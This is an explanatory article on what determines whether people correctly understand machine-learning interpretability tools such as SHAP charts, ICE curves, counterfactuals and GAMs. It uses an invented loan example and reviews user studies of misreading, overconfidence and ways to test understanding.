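# What Determines Whether People Understand Interpretability Tools Correctly

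## Interpretability tools and what it means to understand a model

Interpretability tools are software that shows people how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule learned from past examples, and that rule is often too large for anyone to read. Practitioners call such models black boxes, and the usual cases are neural networks and large collections of decision trees. An interpretability tool presents part of a model's behaviour in a readable form, such as a bar chart, a curve or a sentence. Many people use "explainability tool" or "XAI tool" (for explainable AI) to mean the same thing.

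An accurate display can still give its reader a wrong idea of the model. This happens to professionals too. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites research in which data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. Whether readers understand the model correctly depends on who they are, what work they are doing and how the display is designed.

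### One loan application, five displays

For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applications. The model's inputs, called features, are each applicant's income, debts and age. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.65. One applicant owes £20,000 and scores 0.50, so the bank refuses the loan. All figures about this bank, here and later, are invented.

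The bank might show the applicant a SHAP chart. SHAP is a feature-attribution method, meaning that it gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on an additive formula:

f(x) = φ0 + Σφi

Here f(x) is the score for applicant x, φ0 is the base value (the model's average prediction) and each φi is the contribution of one feature. For the refused applicant the sum runs:

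0.50 = 0.30 + 0.25 (income) − 0.10 (debts) + 0.05 (age)

SHAP gets these numbers by starting from the score one would expect before learning anything about the applicant, then adding the features one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected score. The order can matter if features interact. Suppose income and age do in the bank's model. If SHAP adds income before age, income contributes 0.27 and age 0.03. If it adds age first, income contributes 0.23 and age 0.07. SHAP averages over all six possible orders of the three features, which gives 0.25 for income and 0.05 for age. Debts don't interact with either feature, so they contribute −0.10 in every order.

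The chart shows that the applicant's debts pulled the score down by 0.10 compared with the average application. This does not mean that paying off the debts would raise the score by 0.10, because the bar compares the applicant's debts with the average debt, not with zero debt. Suppose the model takes off 0.01 for every £1,000 owed and applicants owe £10,000 on average. This applicant owes £20,000, which is £10,000 more than average, so the bar shows −0.10. Clearing the whole debt would add 0.20 and bring the score to 0.70, enough for the loan.

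The comparison group is also a choice. If the bank compared the applicant only with successful borrowers, who owe £5,000 on average, the debts bar would be −0.15, even though the model and the applicant were the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method involves such choices. They also warn that most attributions do not measure what would happen if someone intervened on a feature, and that confusing attributions with the effects of interventions is a major source of misinterpretation.

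A reader who knew the average debt could still work out the right answer here, because the score changes linearly with debt. This doesn't work with more flexible models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for model classes as rich as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing on whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output. This is partly because of the reference group, which makes the attribution depend on how the model behaves for cases that may be nothing like the applicant. For example, a different bank's model could show −0.10 for debts and still lower the score of someone who cleared them, perhaps because people with no borrowing score badly.

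Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs instead. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve does this for a single feature. To plot one for debt, the tool keeps the applicant's income and age fixed, runs the model with different debt figures and plots the scores. The refused applicant's curve passes through 0.50 at £20,000 and reaches 0.70 at zero. Readers can use this curve to answer the question that they could not answer with the SHAP chart.

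A partial dependence plot averages the ICE curves of all applicants into one line, which can hide large differences between them. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised the outcome in about half of them and lowered it just as steeply in the rest. The fitted model's partial dependence plot was nearly flat, which suggested that the feature hardly mattered, but the ICE curves showed the two opposite slopes. The bank's plot for age could be flat for the same reason if scores rise with age among high earners and fall with age among low earners.

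A counterfactual explanation states which change to an input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation holds everything else constant and usually gives the smallest change that would have been enough. Several can be true at once, since owing less might also have got the applicant the loan. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a varied set of explanations may help people more than the single smallest change, because some features, such as age, are hard or impossible for a person to alter.

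The bank could also do without a black box and build a glass-box model, one that people can read directly. A generalised additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each feature. To score an applicant, it takes the height of each curve at that applicant's value and adds the heights up:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj)

The function g converts between this sum and the scale of the output. This confuses people because the sum is usually in log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes, so a contribution of 0.4 does not mean 40 percentage points. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern GAM that can also include terms for pairs of features, such as the income and age term the bank would need. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, it ranked cases as well as a leading black-box method (both scored 0.928, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).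 *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes it as a leading example of a glass box, with exact explanations of single predictions. However, Hong and colleagues point out that even a transparent model is hard for people to follow when it has very many variables.

The SHAP chart, the ICE curve and the counterfactual are local explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction. A partial dependence plot is a global explanation, meaning that it describes the model's overall behaviour. A GAM offers both, since its curves describe the whole model and the heights of those curves at one applicant's feature values explain that applicant's score.

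### What counts as understanding

Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a practical one from earlier work by Speith and colleagues, in which understanding something means having certain abilities with regard to it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) makes a related distinction between comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something. On either account, the useful question is what the refused applicant can do after looking at the display.

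Reading an explanation correctly and recognising what it leaves open are different abilities, and people can have the first without the second. Someone may understand that debts pulled this score down by 0.10 compared with the average application, but not realise that the explanation doesn't give the effect of clearing them. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and ICE curves for one credit applicant. All nine could name the most important features from the SHAP chart, but four also took the bars to show which way a feature ought to change, which is the applicant's mistake about the debts. The interviewees rarely concluded that information was missing, and instead reasoned from an assumption about how the chart worked. The interviews show how the error comes about,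 though nine are too few to show how common it is.

Understanding how the model behaves also requires a mental model, a picture of the system that a user relies on to predict what it will do. Even if the applicant reads one SHAP chart perfectly, they have little basis for predicting a neighbour's score. The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that understanding one prediction and understanding a whole model may be different kinds of understanding that rely on different mental processes.

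*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 200 people could predict a simulated AI's classifications of line graphs. Parts of each graph were highlighted, meant to show what the AI had based its classification on. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers on 20 more without feedback. Even among those whose highlights were fully correct, only some predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI was using, so people can predict a model's answers without being able to explain them correctly.

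Feeling that one understands a model is different from having any of these abilities. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding with the statement "I understand how the model works", but a participant whose mental model is badly wrong can sincerely agree with it. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), Labarta, Hoang and colleagues gave 455 people tasks with heatmaps, images that mark in colour which regions mattered to a model. Average accuracy was 51 per cent, while average confidence was 73 per cent. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's self-ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which users in practice cannot check.

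Trust is also separate from understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* asked a separate question about trust in the model's prediction. The applicant may trust the score because the chart looks carefully made, and a developer may distrust it because they understand the model thoroughly.

Good decisions do not prove understanding either. A loan officer who follows an accurate model without understanding it will decide well most of the time. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by accepting the explanations that looked sensible and rejecting the others, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works.

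### Unfaithful explanations and misread ones

That imaginary tool produces unfaithful explanations. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation loses something by simplifying. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

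The refused applicant could therefore reach a wrong conclusion in two ways. If the chart shows −0.10 for debts but the model does not use debts, the explanation is unfaithful and will mislead even a careful reader. If the −0.10 is right but the applicant expects to gain 0.10 by clearing the debts, the explanation is faithful and the applicant has misread it. A better algorithm can fix an unfaithful explanation but not a misreading, and the question of what determines correct understanding is mainly about misreading.

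*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a second paper by the same two researchers, shows that people can take a faithful explanation to mean something it doesn't. It examines text classifiers with two parts, one that selects words from the text and one that makes a decision using only those words. The highlighted words are faithful by construction, because the second part sees nothing else. A reader naturally assumes that the decision rests on what the words mean, but the first part could decide the answer itself and pass it on in a code, such as the positions of the words it highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to guess the classifiers' decisions from those positions alone. On one news dataset with four categories, it guessed right about 41 per cent of the time for two of the three classifiers they tried, against 25 per cent by chance.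 As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the classifiers used such a code, only that faithfulness did not rule it out.

The experiment by Baer and colleagues addresses the same point from the user's side. They set the correctness of the highlights at four levels. Participants predicted the AI less well at 70 per cent correctness than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The data showed no conclusive difference between 85 and 100 per cent, and even at 100 many participants were still guessing. Faithfulness therefore matters to understanding, but making highlights more faithful does not necessarily help people understand the model better.

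The two kinds of failure are not always easy to tell apart. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Much of this disagreement can arise because the methods make different assumptions, and each can be correct under its own. For example, the debts bar is −0.10 when the comparison group is all applicants and −0.15 when it is successful applicants. If the chart does not name the comparison group, the reader has to guess it, and whether to blame the reader or the chart for a wrong guess is partly a matter of taste.

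### Who reads explanations, and what shapes the reading

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders develop the model. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, check it. Consumers use its output in their own work. For example, bank staff must explain a refusal to a customer, and one interviewee said the staff often want to know the reason more than the customer does. One person can have several roles.

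That scheme describes work inside organisations and hardly covers the people affected by decisions. Wachter and colleagues focus on these people and say an explanation could help them understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change for a better result next time. Together, the two accounts give four kinds of user: developers; auditors and researchers who examine models; professionals who decide with a model's help; and people affected by decisions.

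These labels describe what someone wants from a tool but say little about what that person knows. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier schemes for mixing the two. An auditor without a developer's training may still need detail about single predictions, as a developer does. Doctors and patients both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need very different explanations. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge separately, by type (formal, practical or personal) and by subject (machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting). On this view, the refused applicant may know nothing about SHAP but can still know more about the debts than anyone else involved.

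The user's background is one of three groups of factors that affect how they read an explanation. Labarta and colleagues use much the same grouping in their model of how people take in explanations: the individual's knowledge, the goals set by the task, and the display. Knowledge of chart conventions helps people take in what a display shows, and knowledge of the model and the method helps them interpret it. Goals direct attention, so a loan officer with a queue of files may look only for the longest bar. The display determines what people can notice, such as whether the words "compared with the average applicant" appear near the −0.10.

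## Choosing questions that show whether a user has understood

Most researchers who propose explanation methods do not test what people understand from the resulting displays. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database, but could confirm a test on people in only 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because they looked inside a paper only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their list left out "user study". But they point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7 per cent.

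In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer set questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers identified user studies in 11 per cent of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56 per cent. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had run a user study, and 15 did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

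Many of the existing tests are also weak. Suh and colleagues found papers whose whole evaluation was a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" The table gives some alternative questions for the example of the refused loan applicant, who owed £20,000, scored 0.50 and needed 0.65. The last row is a self-rating, for comparison.

| Type of question | Example at the bank | Right answer |
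|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Here are another applicant's income, debts and age. Will the model's score reach 0.65? | Whatever the model returns |
| Counterfactual simulation | If the refused applicant owed £5,000, would the bank lend? | Yes, the score would be 0.65 |
| Planted fault | Some of these recommendations are wrong. Which ones? | The ones the tester altered |
| Reading question | Did the debts pull this score up or down compared with the average application? | Down |
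| Out-of-scope question | How much would clearing the debts raise the score? | "Cannot tell from this SHAP chart" |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? | None |

### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, the user sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and its output, then predicts what the model would return after a stated change to the input. In a harder version, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, the user must say which change would flip the output. A user who understands the bank's model could answer that the applicant must owe £5,000 or less. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal supplied the changes themselves because that is easier to run on a large scale.

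These tests are meant to measure the user's mental model, but people can score well without one if the questions are chosen carelessly. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to prevent this. Some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case and displays the model's output for that case. In the forward test, users therefore studied explanations of some cases and made predictions about others. Users can also do well by ignoring the model and guessing the truth. One of the models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and was right about 83 per cent of the time, so anyone who could guess the real incomes would have matched most of its outputs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, which lowers the score for this strategy to 50 per cent. They also required users to predict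 every case, so that a rule covering only a few easy cases would not get an inflated score.

Under these conditions, most explanations made no clear difference. The researchers tested five methods on 32 students, using income records and film reviews, and compared each student's predictions before and after the student saw explanations. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points. A method that shows the stored example most similar to the input raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by nearly 10 points. The margins of error were around 9 points either way, so some of the other methods may have had benefits too small for this experiment to detect.

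A low score in forward simulation can also come from forgetting. The students could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem, but automatic edits can produce inputs that nobody would meet in practice, such as the altered film review "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

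High scores can also mislead. Most people would guess that owing less helps a loan application, so a correct answer about debts is weak evidence that they understood the chart. It is better to ask about cases where the model departs from common sense. For example, if the bank's model lowers scores with age among low earners, a question about an older low earner will show who is guessing. The tester should also ask users to explain their answers, since some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted well but described the wrong pattern.

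Researchers still use simulation tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual version to explanations of language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives such tests to both people and other language models acting as judges. A judge model's score may show that an explanation contains useful information, but researchers need human participants to learn what people take from it.

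### Making real decisions and catching faults

Loan officers decide about applicants with the model's recommendation on the screen. Predicting the model's output is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for that decision, and results from it may not carry over to real decisions.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested nearly identical explanations in a proxy task and a real task. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal. The researchers made the AI wrong on a quarter of the meals. The explanation was four photographs of similar meals for half of the meals, and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task,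 other participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations to help.

| Result | Proxy task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
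| Correct answers when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the proxy task and the real one. In the real task, people also caught more of the AI's errors with the explanation they trusted less, and a designer would not have expected this from the proxy results. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up supports this. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend more closely, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud is a standard way to study how people use software, but it may change the behaviour that researchers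 want to observe.

One experiment about food helps explain why the literature is hard to interpret, though it cannot show how often proxy results fail to carry over. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which user studies often had conflicting results about how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance, mainly because researchers had evaluated the explanations in different ways.

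The researchers planted the AI's errors in the meals experiment, so they could count how many people caught them. To test developers and auditors, a tester can plant a fault in the model itself. Suppose heavy borrowers often leave the bank's debt question blank. The tester could record every blank as zero and retrain the model. The ICE curve for debt would then probably dip at £0, because many of the people recorded as debt-free would owe a great deal. A developer who understands the curve should notice the dip and ask about it.

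This kind of test resembles the work that developers and auditors do, but it needs sound cases among the faulty ones. Otherwise a participant who objects to everything will get full marks. In the meals experiment, people with ingredient lists answered correctly 81 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong, and a single average would have hidden the difference. The tester should also ask participants how they found the fault, because they may have noticed it without understanding the AI. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that anyone who knows churros could spot.

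### Why people overrate their own understanding

Asking people how well they understand something is easier than testing them, but they tend to overrate themselves. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

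The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to an estimate from two of the original experiments. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the effect again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

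Psychologists disagree about the cause. One suggestion is that people confuse knowing what a thing does, or what its parts are, with knowing how it works. A SHAP chart could easily encourage this confusion, because it names the model's features and gives each one a number without showing how the model combines them.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people without technical training fall for the illusion when they use SHAP. Participants played private lenders on an invented loan platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100), using seven features. Red shading marked the details that raised a borrower's risk above the base value of 32 per cent, and blue marked those that lowered it. For example,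 having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load new requests and invent a borrower to see the prediction change.

The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 did the study online alone. Those working alone first spent five minutes with the model's predictions and no explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. They rated their understanding after every stage. A rating of 1 meant knowing which features the model used, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the features interacted.

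| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more, but neither group did well on the questions. On average, the supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online participants 2.66. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.9, since six questions had five options and two had three. By the end, 63 per cent of the supervised group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

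Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, showing how they built beliefs about the whole model from explanations of single loans. They scanned the colours for patterns, and one looked for "global heuristics that always apply". When a case broke the pattern, they often changed one detail at a time to find out why. All six realised that features interacted, but often misjudged how much this mattered. Some remembered striking fragments, such as the idea that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Some also assumed that each feature always pushes in one direction, and called the AI illogical when one did not. The shading was accurate for each loan, but participants could not tell how typical any one loan was.

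Part of the fall in ratings may have nothing to do with the model. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lowers people's ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. They warn that second ratings can drop even if nothing happens in between. Chromik and colleagues had no group that only rated itself twice. But the online group's rating barely moved over two repeats, then fell by a point when people saw their results, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The supervised group's rating fell as soon as they had to write their account, perhaps because they put in more effort; they spent an average of 11 minutes on it, against 7 for the online group.

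The wording of a self-rating matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can refer to a device's mechanism or to how to operate it. A loan officer who agrees with "I understand how the model works" may mean only that they know how to use the screen.

Questions about satisfaction have a similar weakness. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best ages for invented Americans to claim their state pensions. During practice, one group saw useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group saw empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third saw none. In the test that followed, answers were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations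 and 3.1 years after empty ones, but those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI that had given the explanations.

Ratings were still somewhat informative in the same experiment, since people who felt better prepared by the practice made smaller errors (the correlation between rating and error was −0.39). But the ratings were more closely related to how well each person had done than to which explanations they had seen, so they are a poor guide for choosing a display. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that users predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly, although their data could not rule out a small link.

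### Questions the display cannot answer

Reading questions check whether people can get information from the display. They are easy to write and mark, and a person who fails them is unlikely to understand the model through that display. However, someone can pass them all and still believe that clearing the debts would add 0.10 to the score. Out-of-scope questions are meant to catch this mistake.

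In the second part of *Explanation Navigator*, an online study, Xuan and colleagues used a test with four in-scope and six out-of-scope questions. All ten offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation". For a SHAP chart, the in-scope questions asked which two features had affected the score most, and whether a certain feature had pushed it up or down. The out-of-scope questions asked what would happen if a feature increased, what the applicant could change to reach a certain score, and whether a feature mattered most for every applicant.

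The right answers depend on the display. An ICE curve shows what happens to the score as a feature increases, so users can answer a question about that from the curve, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the current score. The tester therefore has to check, for every display, which questions users can answer from it.

Scoring such a test takes some care. Imagine three people who take it:

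| Participant | In-scope (of 4) | Out-of-scope (of 6) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always answers "cannot tell" | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Ben reads the chart perfectly but never answers "cannot tell" | 4 | 0 | 40% |
| Cara reads well and notices half of the limits | 3 | 3 | 60% |

Ana can beat Ben and tie with Cara without looking at the chart. Ben cannot score more than 40 per cent, however well he reads it. These scores depend on the mix of questions. With six in-scope questions and four out-of-scope, Ana would score 40 per cent and Ben 60, although neither had changed. Giving the two kinds of question equal weight does not help, because Ana and Ben would then both score 50 per cent.

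The tester should therefore report the two sub-scores separately, as Xuan and colleagues did alongside the overall score. Ana's 0 and 100 per cent show that she learned nothing from the chart. Ben's 100 and 0 show that he can read the chart but needs help with its limits. Separating mistakes on in-scope questions by type is also useful, since "cannot tell" suggests too much caution and a wrong choice suggests a misreading.

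A person who picks "cannot tell" may only mean "I don't know". The wording "from this explanation" helps a little, and a separate "I don't know" option would help more.

### Comparing confidence with correctness

After each answer, the tester can also ask how sure the person is that it is right, from 0 to 100 per cent. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their results, so that they are right about 80 per cent of the time when they are 80 per cent sure. The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. In the heatmap study by Labarta and colleagues, this was 73 minus 51, or 22 points of overconfidence.

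This gap also needs to be calculated separately for the two types of question. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, gets all four in-scope questions right with 90 per cent confidence. He is 85 per cent confident on the six out-of-scope questions but gets only one right. He is slightly underconfident about reading the chart (90 per cent confident, 100 per cent correct) and very overconfident about what it leaves out (85 per cent confident, 17 per cent correct). The combined figures, 87 per cent confident and 50 per cent correct, would make him look overconfident about both.

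A gap of zero between confidence and accuracy can also mislead. Someone who is 50 per cent confident about every answer and gets half of them right has no gap, but their confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The tester should also compare average confidence on correct answers with average confidence on wrong ones. This comparison is possible even with a scale such as "very unconfident" to "very confident", which Chromik and colleagues used, although the percentage of correct answers can't be subtracted from such ratings. Their online participants were more confident on average than the supervised ones, and less accurate.

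Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, made the comparison with 200 people and four types of explanation. On in-scope statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But on out-of-scope statements, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. A bank that relied on customers to ask for help when they felt unsure would therefore miss many who most needed it.

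## Deciding how much work to leave to the user

Interpretability tools save people work, but people who do less of the work may think less about the result. A developer at the bank who wants to know how the model treats age could choose a method, write the code and plot the curve, or open a tool that has the curve ready, which is much faster. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Interpretability Gone Bad* and found that practitioners answered questions about a model and its data more accurately without a tool.

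### An experiment with 119 practitioners

The participants had worked with machine learning for just over three years on average. They studied 1994 census records of about 45,000 Americans and a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. They worked in an online notebook, a page for running code and seeing its output, and answered questions in a separate survey. The researchers preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data.

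One group had no interpretability tool but could write code to make their own charts, with optional hints about useful functions. Two groups had ready-made plots, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP applied to a black-box model. The other two groups had interactive dashboards. Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard used the same GAM and let people filter the data, compare groups and look up counterfactuals. Google's What-If Tool used the same black-box model and SHAP, and let people edit someone's details and see how the prediction changed.

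The data had two faults. The researchers introduced one by replacing the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This would tend to create a false peak at 38 in the model's age curve, which an accurate tool would display. The other fault was already in the data, which recorded each person's education twice, as a category and as a number.

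Participants answered five multiple-choice questions: which feature to drop from the model, which ages were most likely to go with a high income, what the model had predicted for one person and why, why it had misjudged another, and which change would flip a third prediction. Each question had two right options and three wrong ones. People could reach one of the right options by a shortcut as well as by careful study. One wrong option matched the most eye-catching part of the chart, one matched common beliefs about income, and one had no particular appeal.

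For example, participants with tools saw a chart of each feature's contribution to one person's score, with the prediction cropped out. The model had predicted a high income because the positive contributions added up to more than the negative ones. The eye-catching wrong answer was a low income because the intercept (the base value that the contributions start from) was strongly negative. The common-sense wrong answer was a low income because the person had never married. Anyone who added up the bars would get the question right, but someone who only glanced at the one large negative bar could get it wrong.

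| Average result | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-rated effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Kaur and colleagues describe people with tools as 17 per cent less accurate, but the difference is 17 percentage points. The relative fall is larger, at about 28 per cent for the SHAP group. Of the five questions, people without a tool got about three right and people with one got about two. Someone choosing at random would also get about two right, since two of the five options were correct. The four tools did not differ measurably in accuracy.

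### Stopping at an answer that seems good enough

Kaur and colleagues explain these results with bounded rationality, an idea the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. Economic theory had often assumed a perfectly rational person who knows every option, foresees all the consequences and picks the best. Simon wanted a theory for real people, who have limited information and limited ability to process it. Thinking also takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. A perfectly rational person would calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

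Real people often satisfice, which means they stop when they find an option they consider good enough. This is different from choosing at random, and it usually works. For example, someone ordering dinner from an app can pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu. Satisficing causes trouble when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer, as it does for the applicant who misreads the debts bar.

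The four tools seem to have encouraged shortcuts in two ways. People with GAM or SHAP plots reported little effort and rated their tools easy to use. Some said the plots agreed with common sense, and they looked no further. People with dashboards finished just as quickly but reported much more effort and used more hints. One called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate", and a user of the Explanation Dashboard complained of "too many clicks for one small change". Kaur and colleagues call the first pattern satisficing and the second "surviving", because people with dashboards took shortcuts to escape an unpleasant task.

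The researchers had predicted that dashboards would keep people working longer with less effort, but the opposite happened. They applied the label "surviving" only after seeing the results. The label fits what people wrote about the dashboards, but it still needs its own test.

The low scores could also mean that people with tools were just guessing. The paper's counts and accuracy scores are enough to work out which kinds of answer each group chose.

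| Answers chosen | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% | 40% |
| Wrong but tempting | 35% | 46% | 38% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| Wrong and not tempting | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% | 20% |

People with tools chose tempting wrong answers more often than people without, but random guessing would have produced much the same result. Among the groups with tools, only the GAM group clearly differed from guessing, mainly because its members avoided the unappealing option. However, most of the tempting wrong answers people chose matched the eye-catching part of the chart, while guessing would have split their choices evenly between those answers and the ones that matched common sense. This better evidence shows that the displays misled at least some people, although others may have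 guessed.

People without a tool gave the same tempting wrong answers as people with one, but less often. Of their 51 wrong answers, 44 were tempting.

### What the group without a tool did differently

The group without a tool also had some explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand models better without them. It compared explanations that people saw immediately with explanations that they had to fetch or build. The hints for the group without a tool included code for ranking the features and calculating partial dependence, and the hint for the question about what the model had predicted contained the contribution chart itself. On average, people in this group opened three of the five hints.

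People without a tool also read documentation and wrote code far more often than the others. This may have helped them because they spent longer with the data, may have looked at raw records as well as charts, and had to decide what they wanted to know before they could plot it. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these helped. People also spent some of the 19.7 minutes getting code to work, so it wasn't all thinking time. Times within the group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes.

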